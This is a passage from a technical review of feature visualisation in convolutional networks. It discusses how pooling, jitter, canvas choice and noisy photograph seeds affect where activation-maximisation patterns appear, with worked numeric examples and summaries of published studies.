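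Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, applied this approach to convolutional networks they had trained to predict the responses of neurons in mice. For each neuron, they produced 20 images that were as different from one another as possible, each with a predicted response of at least 85% of the maximum. When they showed the images to the mice, the neurons responded on average at 75% of their response to the best image, so the predictions were somewhat too high but broadly right.

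In many of these neurons, one part of the receptive field required a fixed pattern, while the other responded to a texture that could shift. Ding and colleagues tested this division with two further sets of images. Crops from a single texture covering the whole receptive field produced 31% of the response to the varied images, while images with one fixed part and one shifting part produced 86%. Because only one part shifts, a single displacement for the whole image would describe such a neuron badly.

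Strongly exciting images can also differ in ways other than position. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) searched for images as far as possible from a unit's best image while trying to preserve the unit's response. They searched from ten starts for each of 77 class outputs of a ResNet-50 image classifier trained to resist adversarial examples. The resulting images differed more from the best image, pixel by pixel, than shifted, rotated or rescaled copies of it did, but reduced the response less than the most extreme of those copies.

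Even so, the response fell by 34% on average, so most of these images would fall below the 90% threshold that Cadena and colleagues used. Tausani and colleagues conclude that class outputs are not necessarily very robust to shifts, even though they tolerate large changes of other kinds. Searching only for shifted copies can therefore miss much of the variety among optima.

### Pooling and training

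If pooling explains the tolerance to shifts, a network with VGG-19's layers should show it even before training. To see how much of the tolerance comes from the architecture, Cadena and colleagues repeated their search on VGG-19 with random weights. All 256 units they studied in the trained layer were more invariant than the units in the random network, whose responses fell much more as variety was added. Since both networks have the same pooling layers, pooling alone cannot explain the invariance of the trained units. The test counted every kind of variety, so it does not show how much of the difference concerns position.

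An experiment with a different measure seems at first to contradict this result. In *Pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for appropriate deformation stability in CNNs*, Ruderman, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2018) warped photographs by moving points on a grid by up to 10 pixels in each direction, then measured how much the activations in each layer changed. Before training, networks with max pooling were less sensitive to the warping than networks with strided convolutions. The networks with pooling became more sensitive during training, and both kinds ended up with a similar pattern of sensitivity across their layers. Tests with five ways of reducing the resolution, on a data set of smaller images, gave much the same result.

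Cadena and colleagues report that training makes units more invariant, whereas in the experiment by Ruderman and colleagues it made networks with pooling more sensitive. The results probably differ because Cadena and colleagues looked for changes that a single unit tolerates in its preferred images, while Ruderman and colleagues applied random distortions to photographs and compared whole layers. A unit can become more tolerant of variations in its own pattern even as its layer as a whole responds more to distortions. Both sets of results imply that the positions of the pooling layers are not enough to predict a trained network's tolerance.

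Ruderman and colleagues attribute much of the learned stability to smooth filters, in which neighbouring weights differ little. Such a filter acts roughly like a blur followed by a coarser filter, so it can partly replace a pooling layer. When they smoothed the random filters of an untrained network, the network became more stable. Training on photographs also made the filters smoother, with or without pooling layers. Removing pooling may therefore leave many near-ties, although the experiment did not involve activation maximisation.

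Cadena and colleagues found less variety at the 90% threshold in the early layers of ResNet-50 than in VGG-19, which was trained on the same photographs, and far fewer units that tolerated shifts of a texture. The crops of the best texture resembled the six varied images for almost none of the ResNet-50 units. Averages of two optimised images still excited these units strongly, which suggests that the units tolerate small local changes. ResNet-50 has only one max-pooling layer, near the input, while the third block of VGG-19 comes after two such layers. This fits the explanation from pooling, but the networks also differ in other ways, such as the connections in ResNet-50 that carry activations past some of its layers.

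AlexNet, VGG and ResNet-50 all date from 2015 or earlier, so these numbers may not apply to newer image models.

### Networks with anti-aliasing or without pooling

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the displacement between activation-maximisation runs in an anti-aliased network or in one without pooling. The closest evidence comes from experiments that shift ordinary images and observe how the network's output changes.

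Lee and colleagues moved 200 cut-out objects across a white background, one pixel at a time, and compared the activations near the network's output for every position. In the standard versions of AlexNet, ResNet-50 and MobileNet-v2, the similarity between activations rose and fell in a regular grid. A researcher could measure a two-dimensional translation curve in the same way, by moving a finished visualisation instead of an object.

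Anti-aliasing largely removed this grid but did little for larger shifts. The table gives the average cosine similarity between activations in ResNet-50 for the smaller of two object sizes. A similarity of 1 means that two sets of activations are proportional. Each row compares all the positions of an object with one reference position.

| Reference position | Standard ResNet-50 | Anti-aliased ResNet-50 |
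|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.949 | 0.962 |
| Top left | 0.921 | 0.909 |

Lee and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier to tell from ResNet-50's output whether an object was in the left or right half of the image. For the larger objects, it was right 99% of the time with both versions of the network. ResNet-50 averages its last maps over all positions before it computes the output, so if shifting the image only shifted those maps, the output would contain no information about position. The maps must therefore change in other ways too, for instance because of subsampling and the image borders. As a result, a class output can be higher for some positions than for others, even though the final pooling layer weights all positions equally.

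Alabau-Bosque and colleagues linked the regular rise and fall to pooling. They trained small networks on handwritten digits, with pooling windows two, three or four pixels wide, followed by global average pooling. As they shifted the digits, accuracy fell and recovered with a period equal to the window's width. In VGG-16, shifts of up to 50 pixels reduced accuracy on photographs by 9 percentage points on average. A version that also applied global average pooling after each max-pooling layer lost 5 points. The researchers attribute the remaining periodic sensitivity to aliasing in the max-pooling layers. The translation curve of a visualisation may show the same period, but accuracy over many photographs does not measure how strongly one unit responds.

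Researchers have also reduced aliasing in vision transformers. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) reports how often a small transformer's prediction stayed the same after a random shift, with pixels that left one side of the image re-entering on the other. The redesign raised this figure from 83.7% to 99.2% for whole-pixel shifts and from 82.0% to 98.7% for shifts that included half pixels.

Such improvements could make the position of a visualisation less certain. If a class score does not change when the image moves, every shifted copy of the best image scores equally well. The figures for the transformer do not show whether the score stays constant, because the predicted class can stay the same while its score changes. A translation curve for the class score would show this for a given network.

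## Choosing the target, the canvas and the jitter

Training determines how much a unit tolerates shifts, but the user's choice of target, image size and random shifts during the search determines how much of that tolerance the search can exploit. Each of these settings can hold a pattern in place or let it move.

### One unit, a whole channel or a class

If the target is a single unit, the pattern has to form inside that unit's receptive field. Just before the fifth pool of VGG-16, choosing the adjacent unit moves the pattern's expected position by 16 pixels. As before, each pool below the unit can double the number of possible offsets, so the four pools leave up to 16 in each row.

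The average of a whole channel does not favour any position, and it also rewards repetition. Take a channel with a ReLU and no bias, and limit the image to norm ρ. One copy of the filter uses up the whole norm and produces a response of ρ‖w‖. Now divide the norm among K copies, far enough apart that the filter never touches two at once. The squared norms of the copies must add up to ρ², so each copy has norm ρ/√K and produces a response of ρ‖w‖/√K. Together they give

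K · ρ‖w‖/√K = √K · ρ‖w‖

Four copies therefore score twice as much as one, and 16 score four times as much. For a single unit, dividing the fixed norm among K copies lowers the response by a factor of √K, because only one copy can lie where the unit responds most. If the search uses the penalty λ‖x‖² instead of a fixed norm, each extra copy adds the same net amount to the objective, so the copies spread until the image is full.

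A negative bias b limits the repetition, because each copy has to overcome it separately. If we count only the response at each copy's own position, K copies give a total of √K·ρ‖w‖ − K|b|, which is largest at K = (ρ‖w‖/(2|b|))². With ρ‖w‖ = 10 and b = −1, 25 copies give the largest total, 25, while a single copy gives 9.

Copies can also overlap. In the six-pixel row, the blurred band again scores highest, with a total response of 4.472 against 3.464 for two separate copies, because the filter's weights add up to 2 and overlapping copies reinforce one another. The weights of an edge filter such as (1, −1) add up to zero, so copies of it at every position cancel except at the two ends. The best image for this filter is a tiling, a row of alternating bright and dark pixels.

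A tiling can move by one stride without changing the channel's total activation, apart from effects at the borders. If there are gaps between the copies, each copy can also move on its own. A picture made this way can show what a channel responds to, but its layout does not indicate where the pattern lies in a photograph.

Repetition can even hide the pattern. Cadena and colleagues describe a VGG-19 unit that, when maximised alone, produces a circular shape in the top right of its receptive field, with rays pointing to the bottom left. In the texture they optimised for their shift-invariance index, only a field of slanted edges remains. They consider that procedure similar to maximising the channel on a large image. A user who saw only the texture would probably call the unit an edge detector.

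*Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (Kobayashi and Shouno, 2020) compares maximising the centre unit of a map with maximising the average of the whole channel in ResNet34, using layers where the receptive field is 11, 27 or 59 pixels wide. The images for the centre unit resembled the average of the photograph patches that excited it. The images for the channel looked better but varied with the experimental conditions. Kobayashi and Shouno started from a blank image, on which all units far from the border respond equally, so the border may have influenced where the patterns formed.

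When the target is a class score, its effect on position depends on the network's last layers. ResNet-50 and MobileNet apply global average pooling just before the class scores, so the argument for tiling also applies to the class. The first fully connected layer of VGG-16 has a separate weight for every position in the map, so the score can depend on where the object appears. That dependence is often too weak to produce a single, well-placed object. Mahendran and Vedaldi maximised the scores for a tree frog, a black swan, a goose and a cheeseburger in AlexNet, VGG-16 and a third network with fully connected layers. They could easily recognise several parts or whole instances of each object, but the images were fragmented and scrambled.

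A more recent comparison also suggests that using separate weights for each position does little to fix the layout. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear classifiers to recognise concepts such as "car" from ResNet50's activations, then searched for images whose activations pointed in the same direction as the classifier's weights. Some classifiers had separate weights for each position and others had one weight per channel. For most training methods, the two versions led to similar images. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues judged this by eye and did not measure displacement.

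The choice between one position and an average also arises with sparse autoencoders. Park and colleagues average each feature's map over all positions for their later analyses, but a single point on the map would be the suitable target for an overlay on one of their microscope images.

### The canvas and the receptive field

The canvas is the image that the search changes. It can be as small as the receptive field or as large as the network's normal input. Cadena and colleagues used a canvas the size of the receptive field, so that each channel produced only one number. They limited the canvas's norm to half the average norm of photograph patches of the same size, because the patterns tended to occupy only the centre. To compare the resulting image with a photograph, the user places it over the unit's receptive field in the photograph.

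Padding complicates the choice of canvas size. The units just before the fifth pool of VGG-16 have a receptive field 196 pixels wide. A canvas of that width produces a map of 12 by 12 units, all of whose receptive fields extend past the edge of the canvas. Without padding, the map shrinks to a single unit whose receptive field is exactly the canvas.

On a full-size canvas, the pattern appears directly in the coordinates of the photograph. The gradient is exactly zero outside the receptive field, so with plain gradient ascent on the pixels those areas keep their starting values. There are two common exceptions:

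- Rescaling to a fixed norm and L2 decay multiply every pixel, including those outside the field. Noise outside the field also uses up part of the norm.
- A search that adjusts spatial frequencies instead of pixels spreads its changes, because each frequency extends across the whole image. Strengthening the low frequencies, as in *Feature Visualization*, has the effect of blurring the gradient, which carries it past the edge of the field.

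Changes outside the receptive field therefore don't show that the unit uses those pixels. The part of the field that matters may also be much smaller than the theoretical field. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed a photograph of a monkey from the central five by five positions of each layer's maps, using a regulariser that favoured leaving unused areas empty. In some layers, the reconstructed area was considerably smaller than the theoretical field.

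### Finding the right unit for a given photograph

To find the unit, the user runs the photograph through the network and looks up where the channel's map is strongest. The position of a unit in the map then gives the position of its field. In VGG-16, counting pixels and units from zero, unit i in a row just before the fifth pool is centred on pixel

7.5 + 16i

and its field extends 98 pixels to either side. For a pattern centred on pixel 40, near the left edge of a photograph, the nearest is unit 2, whose centre is at 39.5.

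The unit with the strongest response is not always the one nearest the pattern, because the fields overlap heavily and a unit may respond to something else in its field. One check is to cover the pattern with a plain patch and run the photograph again. If the response hardly changes, something else excited the unit, and there is no reason to expect its visualisation to match the pattern.

The field of unit 2 runs from pixel −58 to pixel 137, so almost a third of its width lies on padding. Only 4 units in this 14 by 14 map have a field completely inside a 224-pixel image. For most patterns near an edge, no unit has a field that is both well centred on the pattern and completely inside the image.

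At the first layer, zero padding is equivalent to the mean colour, because the network subtracts that colour from every image. In deeper layers, the biases usually make a plain area of mean colour produce nonzero values, so the padding differs from a plain background. For max pooling, Mahendran and Vedaldi's networks pad with minus infinity, so a padded position is never selected as the maximum.

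A network can therefore use the border as a cue to absolute position. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that their classifiers for concepts such as "building" often relied on a feature in the upper corners of the image, possibly as a sign of sky. Because only one spot lit up, rather than the whole sky, they suspect an effect of the padding. Classifiers with one weight per channel were much less prone to this effect.

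Switching off the padding shows the complete pattern that would most strongly activate an interior unit. For a unit at the edge, keeping the padding and the full-size canvas is more accurate because it matches the conditions for the photograph, although the edge may cut off part of the pattern in the visualisation.

### What jitter does to the optima

Mahendran and Vedaldi define jitter as

[jitter(x; τ)](v, u) = x(v + τ₂, u + τ₁)

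where v and u are the row and column, and τ₁ and τ₂ are whole numbers drawn with equal probability from 0 to T − 1. The result is a view of the canvas that is T − 1 pixels smaller in each direction. Each step draws a new shift, so in the long run the search maximises the average response over all T² views.

Their reason for using jitter has nothing to do with alignment. The early layers of a deep network reduce the resolution strongly, and the shifts compensate by filling in between pixels when the gradient passes back. With jitter, the image for "tree frog" in AlexNet shows larger and crisper structures. They set T to the whole number closest to a quarter of the layer's stride. For VGG-16, the rule gives these values:

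| Layer | Receptive field (pixels) | Stride (pixels) | T | Largest shift (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second pool | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third pool | 44 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Fourth pool | 100 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| Last convolution before the fifth pool | 196 | 16 | 4 | 3 |
| Fifth pool | 212 | 32 | 8 | 7 |

The effect on position is easiest to see with one filter and one max-pooling window of P positions. With jitter, a copy of the filter reaches the full score only if it stays inside the window in all T views. A copy at position c of the canvas appears at positions c, c − 1 and so on down to c − T + 1, and all of these must lie between 1 and P. So c must lie between T and P, which leaves

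P − T + 1

copies with the full score, as long as T is at most P. With P = 4 and T = 2, there are three instead of the four without jitter. The table shows this for the filter (1, 2, −1) on a canvas of seven pixels, of which the network sees six at a time. All images have norm 1.

| Copy at canvas position | Response without a shift | Response with a shift of 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.449 | 0 | 1.225 |
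| 2, 3 or 4 | 2.449 | 2.449 | 2.449 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.449 | 1.225 |
| 1 and 5 together | 1.732 | 1.732 | 1.732 |

A small jitter removes the outermost positions first and so favours the centre of the window. With T = P, only one position is left. Jitter therefore makes repeated runs more consistent, but the resulting position depends on the window and the jitter, not on the photograph. If the pattern in the photograph lies near the edge of the window, jitter pushes the visualisation away from it.

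The image in the last row of the table is a separate, lower peak. It contains two weaker copies of the pattern, and each view shows one of them. A search that starts near this image will stay there, so even a small jitter can produce a duplicated pattern.

Once T exceeds P, no single copy is visible in every view, and several copies score higher on average than one. With P = 4 and T = 8, a single copy is inside the window in at most half the views, and its average score is 1.225. Two copies four pixels apart, each at 71% of the contrast, put one copy in every view and raise the average to 1.732. In general, if T is K times P, one copy gets 1/K of the full score and K separate copies get 1/√K.

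Mahendran and Vedaldi shift the image by at most 7 pixels. Neighbouring positions in the fifth pool of VGG-16 are 16 pixels apart, so the shift cannot move a pattern from one to the next. It does reach across the windows of the first three pools, where small parts of the pattern can move separately.

Jitter also slightly misaligns an overlay. The shifts run in one direction only, so the pattern ends up on average (T − 1)/2 pixels further along the canvas than it would without jitter, or 3.5 pixels for T = 8. Trimming the canvas equally on all sides to the network's input size corrects this.

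### Larger transformations and random crops

The recipe in *Feature Visualization* jitters the image by well over a quarter of the stride. Each step pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, scales it up or down by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. The two shifts alone can add up to 24 pixels. The recipe was mostly used with channel targets, where this does little harm because a shifted pattern excites a neighbouring unit. If the target is a single unit in a layer with a stride of 16, however, the shifts can move the pattern past the next unit.

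If the software scales and rotates the image about its centre, points farther from the centre move more. A point 100 pixels from the centre moves 5 pixels under a 5% change of scale and almost 9 pixels under a rotation of 5 degrees. For a unit near the edge of the map, scaling and rotation therefore act like additional jitter.

Deeper networks tend to need more and larger transformations, according to Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*. They report that the recipe from *Feature Visualization* fails on modern architectures however many transformations it includes, because too much fine detail gets through. Their own method, MACO, describes the image by its spatial frequencies, each with a magnitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where its crests lie). It fixes the magnitudes r at their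 average over a set of natural images and searches only over the phases φ:

φ* = arg max over φ of E[ f(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ}))) ]

Here F⁻¹ turns the frequencies back into an image, τ is a random transformation and E is the average over such transformations.

The magnitude constraint makes the image look more natural but does not fix its position. Shifting an image of width N by d pixels, with pixels that leave one side re-entering on the other, multiplies the component at frequency k by e^{−2πikd/N}, which changes only the phase. Every shifted copy of a MACO image therefore satisfies the constraint equally well.

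MACO needs only two transformations, a random crop and added noise, but the crop moves the pattern much further than ordinary jitter. Each of the 256 steps in the published settings cuts out a piece that covers 25% of the image on average, enlarges it to the full input size and adds noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel. Whether the 25% refers to width or area, the left edge of an average crop can fall anywhere along at least half the image's width. A single unit's receptive field therefore covers a different part of the canvas at almost every step, which favours an image with the pattern in many places.

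Fel and colleagues note that visualisations often contain repeated patterns or unimportant elements. They therefore average the gradients at each pixel over the whole search and make the areas with small gradients transparent. The resulting map shows which parts of the synthetic image mattered during the search, but it does not connect them to places in a photograph.

Both recipes remain in use. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) presents MACO as the modern form of feature visualisation. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used a 2021 implementation of the *Feature Visualization* recipe with its default rotation, scaling and cropping. These defaults suit a picture that only has to show what a target responds to. For an overlay, a better starting point is a single unit, a full-size canvas with pixels as the variables, and either no jitter or jitter well below the stride. If the image has too much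 fine detail, a blur or a total variation penalty can reduce it without moving the canvas.

| Setting | Effect on the position of the pattern |
|---|---|
| Single unit | Confines it to one receptive field, with some freedom left by the pools below |
| Channel average | Leaves it free and rewards repetition |
| Class score after global average pooling | Much like a channel average |
| Class score after fully connected layers | Can prefer some positions, but copies and scrambled parts still occur |
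| Canvas the size of the receptive field | Shows it relative to the field, so the user has to place the picture on the photograph |
| Full-size canvas, pixels as variables | Shows it in the photograph's coordinates |
| Full-size canvas, frequencies as variables | As above, but changes spread outside the receptive field |
| Padding | Can cut it off near an edge and gives the network a cue to absolute position |
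| Jitter up to the width of the pooling window | Favours the centre of the window |
| Jitter beyond the width of the window | Favours several copies |
| Scaling and rotation about the centre | Little effect at the centre, like extra jitter near the edges |
| Random crops, as in MACO | Largely free, with repetition likely |

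## Starting from an input with added noise

Maximising a single unit on a full-size canvas confines the pattern to that unit's receptive field, but the pooling layers below the unit still allow the pattern to appear at many positions within the field. The starting image largely determines which position the search finds. A user who wants the pattern to appear where it does in a photograph can therefore start from that photograph, and repeat the search with fresh noise added each time to check whether the position stays the same.

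### The procedure

The user picks an input that strongly excites the channel, finds the unit that responds to the pattern of interest, and uses that unit as the target in every run.

```
x0 ← chosen input
a0 ← response of the unit to x0
for each run s:
    n ← new Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ
    x ← x0 + n
    repeat N times:
        g ← gradient of the unit's response, minus any penalty
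        x ← x + η·g/‖g‖              a step of length η
    a[s] ← response of the unit to x
    v[s] ← x − (x0 + n)              what the search added
    d[s] ← offset that best aligns v[s] with the pattern in x0
report σ, N, η, a0 and every a[s] and d[s]
```

The baseline a0 comes from the input without noise, because noise alone can raise the response. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) proves that Gaussian noise leaves the expected output of average pooling unchanged but raises that of max pooling. Max pooling tends to select whichever position the noise raised.

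The displacement has to be measured from v, the part that the search added. The finished image still contains the input, so aligning the two nearly always gives zero. Suppose the input has its pattern at position 2 of the six-pixel row, but noise has made position 1 the winner and the search has added a copy there at half the contrast. Ignoring the noise, the product of the finished row with the input's pattern is 6 without a shift and 3 at one pixel to the left. Comparing whole images would therefore give no displacement, while v alone correctly gives one pixel to the left. If the recipe includes L2 decay or rescaling, the seed fades during the run, and the user has to scale it down by the same factor before subtracting it from the finished image. With a decay of 1% per step, only 5% of the seed is left after 300 steps.

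It also helps to show v next to the finished image. The photograph stays unchanged outside the receptive field, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also notes, and a viewer could easily mistake the unchanged area for part of the visualisation.

Small steps make it less likely that a single update changes many winners. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) used 20 steps of length 0.1, so the gradient steps could move the image by a distance of at most 2 in total. The aim is to concentrate changes on the pattern, and plain gradient ascent does this better than optimisers that adjust the step for each pixel. The optimiser that Mahendran and Vedaldi used divides a pixel's step by a measure of its recent gradients. This can make pixels with weak gradients change almost as much as those with strong ones, which spreads changes across the receptive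 field.

If 20 runs all end in the same place, the true share of runs that end elsewhere could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. When the runs agree, averaging their images is safe and reduces the leftover noise to 22% of its original strength. When they disagree, averaging blurs the pattern, as it did with the four copies of the filter.

### How the seed fixes the position and what the noise adds

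Suppose the filter w = (1, 2, −1) is followed by max pooling over four positions, and the search starts from a copy of the pattern at position 2. The input row is 0, 1, 2, −1, 0, 0, and the responses are 0, 6, 0 and −1. Position 2 therefore wins, and every step strengthens the copy there, as in the earlier worked search. Starting from a photograph likewise determines the first winner in every pooling window below the target, so it can fix the positions of small parts as well as that of the whole pattern. In a deep network, later steps can still change some of these winners.

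Without noise, the search gives the same result every time, which can make a position look more certain than it is. For example, the row 1, 2, −1, 1, 2, −1 contains the pattern twice, and the responses at positions 1 and 4 are both 6. Standard software passes the gradient to the first of two tied responses, so the search always strengthens the left copy. With a little noise, about half the runs strengthen the right copy instead, which shows the user that the input does not determine which copy is strengthened.

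Noise can also switch on ReLUs that the input leaves inactive. For example, when average pooling follows a ReLU on each response, the seed with its pattern at position 2 activates only that position, since the responses at positions 1 and 3 are exactly zero. A search from the unaltered seed keeps this single copy, which scores 0.612 at norm 1, even though small changes could improve it. Slight noise makes the responses at positions 1 and 3 positive or negative at random. If both become positive, the search ends at the image (1, 3, 2, 1, −1, 0), which scores 1.000. If only one does, it ends at a narrower band that scores 0.866. In about a fifth of runs neither does, and the single copy remains.

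Adding noise to the photograph tests how much the result depends on fine detail, such as compression artefacts. If barely noticeable noise moves the finished pattern, the visible object did not determine the pattern's position.

### Choosing the noise level

Noise that is too strong erases the information that the seed was meant to supply. For one filter it is possible to calculate where this begins. Let m be the winner's margin, meaning its response minus the response at a rival position q. Independent noise on every pixel changes this margin by a random amount with standard deviation σ‖w_p − w_q‖, where p is the winning position. The rival overtakes the winner with probability

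P( Z > m / (σ‖w_p − w_q‖) )

where Z is a standard normal variable. In the example the margin over position 1 or 3 is 6, and ‖w_p − w_q‖ is √12, or 3.46. The ratio m/‖w_p − w_q‖ is therefore 1.73, which is also the distance from the seed to the nearest image in which the two positions tie.

| Standard deviation of the noise | One particular adjacent position overtakes | Any other position overtakes |
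|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 4% | 9% |
| 2 | 19% | 37% |

A reasonable rule is to keep σ below one third of the distance to the nearest tie:

σ ≤ m / (3‖w_p − w_q‖)

This limits each rival's chance of overtaking to about 0.1%. In the example, the rule allows a standard deviation of up to 0.58, which is more than half the typical pixel value of the seed. Noise this strong is acceptable only because the seed matches the filter perfectly. The faint start image from the earlier worked search had responses of 0.6 at position 4 and 0.5 at position 1, so the rule allows a standard deviation of just 0.01. With a standard deviation of 0.1, position 1 would overtake position 4 in 39% of runs.

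*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* derives a general bound for max pooling. If a window has k positions and its largest activation exceeds the next largest by z standard deviations of the noise on each activation, the chance that noise changes which position has the maximum is at most (k − 1)e^(−z²/4). In the example, the bound gives 0.7% for the weakest noise in the table and 67% for the middle level, both far above the true values. It is mainly useful for showing how quickly the risk falls as the margin grows. The bound also assumes that the noise on each activation is independent, but overlapping filters carry the same pixel noise to neighbouring positions.

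In a deep network, the difference between the gradients of the two responses can replace w_p − w_q, but this approximation holds only for weak noise. A more reliable method is to run perhaps 100 noisy copies of the input through the network, without any optimisation, and count how often the winners change at each pooling layer. Some will change even at low noise levels. If a pattern depends on 100 windows, and each winner has an independent 0.1% chance of changing, at least one changes in about 10% of runs. A change in the first pool of VGG-16 moves a small edge by one pixel, while a change in the fourth moves part of the pattern by eight pixels, so the noise limit should be based on the later pools.

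The noise level also has a lower limit, because very weak noise leaves most inactive ReLUs inactive. If position 4 in the example had its own ReLU, its response of −1 would become positive in 21% of runs at a standard deviation of 0.5, but almost never at 0.1. The two limits may conflict. A user can then try several levels and report the one at which the finished patterns begin to scatter. That level also indicates how firmly the input fixes the position.

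The noise discussed so far is added once, at the start. In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe methods that add a small amount at every step, while the gradients move the image back towards a strong response and a realistic appearance. Without those gradients, the noise would accumulate. After 300 steps with a standard deviation of 0.05 each, the total noise would have a standard deviation of 0.87, which could change the winners in pooling windows with small margins.

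### Other seeds

Plain noise contains no information about the photograph, so the position of the pattern is random. This is acceptable if the user compares the results in a way that ignores position. Truong, Makeig and Delorme (2021), in *Assessing learned features of Deep Learning applied to EEG*, visualised a convolutional network with max pooling that predicts a person's sex from two seconds of brain activity. They produced 20 signals for each class from random starts and compared their power spectra, which show how strong each frequency is but not when it occurs. The signals for the male class had a peak at 7 to 8 Hz that was missing for the female class. A similar comparison of images would show the texture of a pattern but not its position.

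A uniform grey image is a poor starting point for a visualisation that will be overlaid on the input, because it produces the ties described earlier and may leave many ReLUs inactive. The unaltered photograph contains the feature's position, but starting from it gives only one result for each setting, so there is no way to measure how stable that result is.

The search can also start from an average of several photographs. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, developed this method because one unit can respond to very different kinds of image. The unit for "grocery store", for example, responds to both rows of fruit and shop fronts. For each class, they took about 1,300 training images and described each by its 4,096 activations in a late layer of a network much like AlexNet. They reduced these descriptions to two dimensions, grouped them into ten clusters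 and averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster. They then started an ordinary search from each average.

The method produced separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers, and of cinemas from inside and outside. The researchers said that averages of 15 images worked better than single images or averages of 50 or more, but they did not publish that comparison.

Averaging is a disadvantage for alignment. The average of the four copies in the six-pixel row, for example, favoured no position. Photographs in ImageNet usually show one object near the centre, so their average keeps a rough layout, but Nguyen and colleagues found that the search often did not follow the remaining outlines. The cheeseburger and the milk can came out smaller than their outlines in the average images.

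They also blended pairs of photographs from different clusters in varying proportions and used the blends as seeds. The results usually resembled one of the two kinds of image rather than a mixture. Similarly, when a seed for the six-pixel row blends copies of the pattern at positions 1 and 4, the search converges to the stronger copy. The parallel is imperfect because the photographs differed in content as well as position. With a pair of fishing scenes, the search produced the fisherman only when it started from a blend of the two photographs, not from the unblended photograph that showed him.

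### Caricaturisation and DeepDream

Other methods start from a photograph in order to exaggerate what the network already detects in it. Mahendran and Vedaldi call their version caricaturisation. Instead of one unit, it strengthens every unit in a layer that is active for the photograph, in proportion to its activation. Writing φᵢ for the units, the objective is

Σ max(0, φᵢ(x₀)) · φᵢ(x) / Z

where x₀ is the photograph and the constant Z keeps the values in a convenient range. The search starts from x₀ without added noise.

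In a convolutional layer, each term belongs to one position, so the objective itself favours the original layout. If the layer is the response map before pooling, the six-pixel seed gives position 2 a weight of 6 and all other positions a weight of zero, so only a copy at position 2 reaches the highest score. After max pooling, the objective is 6 times the pooled response, so a copy at any of the four positions scores the same, and only the starting input keeps the pattern in place.

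With a photograph of a red fox as the starting image, the first block of layers in VGG-M, a network similar to AlexNet, only made the colours stronger. The second convolutional layer brought out long lines, the fourth round shapes and the fifth the fox's head. The fully connected layers, which have no map of positions, produced mixtures of fox heads, including several in the background where the photograph had none. How well the starting image controlled position therefore depended strongly on the target layer. Caricaturisation has another drawback for overlaying a single pattern, because it exaggerates everything the layer detects and does not show which unit is responsible.

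Caricaturisation was inspired by Inceptionism, now better known as DeepDream, which Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka published at Google in 2015. The usual DeepDream objective is the sum of the squared activations of a whole layer. Its gradient weights each activation by its current value, whereas caricaturisation keeps the weights from the original photograph. A faint pattern in a DeepDream run therefore receives more weight as it grows, which helps explain how animals and eyes can emerge from clouds. The literature uses the name inconsistently. Mahendran and Vedaldi mention it as a nickname for activation maximisation in general, while Sagar (2020), in *Learning Shape Features and Abstractions in 3D Convolutional Neural Networks*, uses it for searches that start from an input.

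### How seeded searches fail

Over a long run, the image can move far from its seed. Nguyen and colleagues started some searches for the "ostrich" class from an average of images that mostly showed wild dogs, cows and giraffes, and still obtained ostriches. One unit in a fully connected layer produced something like a turtle with goggles even when the seed came from human faces or cars. But the results for units in convolutional layers and for most class outputs stayed close to the seed. This is encouraging for overlays, which need a convolutional unit, but the researchers judged closeness by content and did not measure position.

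Seeds that show the right object can also lose their details. Starting from a photograph of ostriches, the search kept the general scene but redrew the birds and added more of them. A stuffed or cut-open pepper turned into a whole one. Nguyen and colleagues offer several explanations, including that whole peppers are more common in the training images, so the search reaches them from a wider range of starting images. They partly attribute the redrawing to total variation and jitter, so a search for one unit without jitter might preserve more. Recording the displacement every few steps would show when a pattern starts to move, and the user could keep the last image before that point.

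In another kind of failure, new patterns spread over the whole image, as the fox heads did. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes this as the typical outcome when optimisation starts from a photograph, the network was not trained for robustness, and nothing keeps the image close to the photograph. Maximising a single unit limits the spread to that unit's receptive field, but in the later layers of VGG-16 that field covers most of the photograph.

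*Feature Accentuation* also notes that if the image is held too close to the photograph, the response rises but the change is as hard to see as in an adversarial example. Shorter runs and smaller steps can have the same effect. Amplifying v makes the change visible, but the result may show only fine-grained noise.

*Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances* (Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem in a convolutional network trained to recognise 35 spoken words from spectrograms, which are images of how the frequencies in a sound change over time. Some searches started from noise and others from real recordings, and listeners rated the clarity of the results from 1 to 5. When the search changed the spectrogram directly, results from noise averaged at least 1.5 for only one word, while those from recordings averaged 3.58. Even unaltered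 recordings scored only about 4, because converting a spectrogram back into sound made them less clear.

The high rating probably reflects the speech already in the recordings more than anything the search added. The direct search had changed seemingly random pixels in the spectrograms. A seed can make a result look or sound better without making it more informative about the network.

Soomro and colleagues also checked the results from noise with a second network of the same design. The first network assigned 96.8% of them to the intended word, but the second gave the same result for only 7.6%. Restricting the search to the output of a decoder trained on speech raised the agreement to 67.5%. Checking a finished visualisation with a second network could help to distinguish a pattern that many networks use from a peculiarity of one, but it would not show whether the pattern is in the right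 place.

### How well researchers have tested the practice

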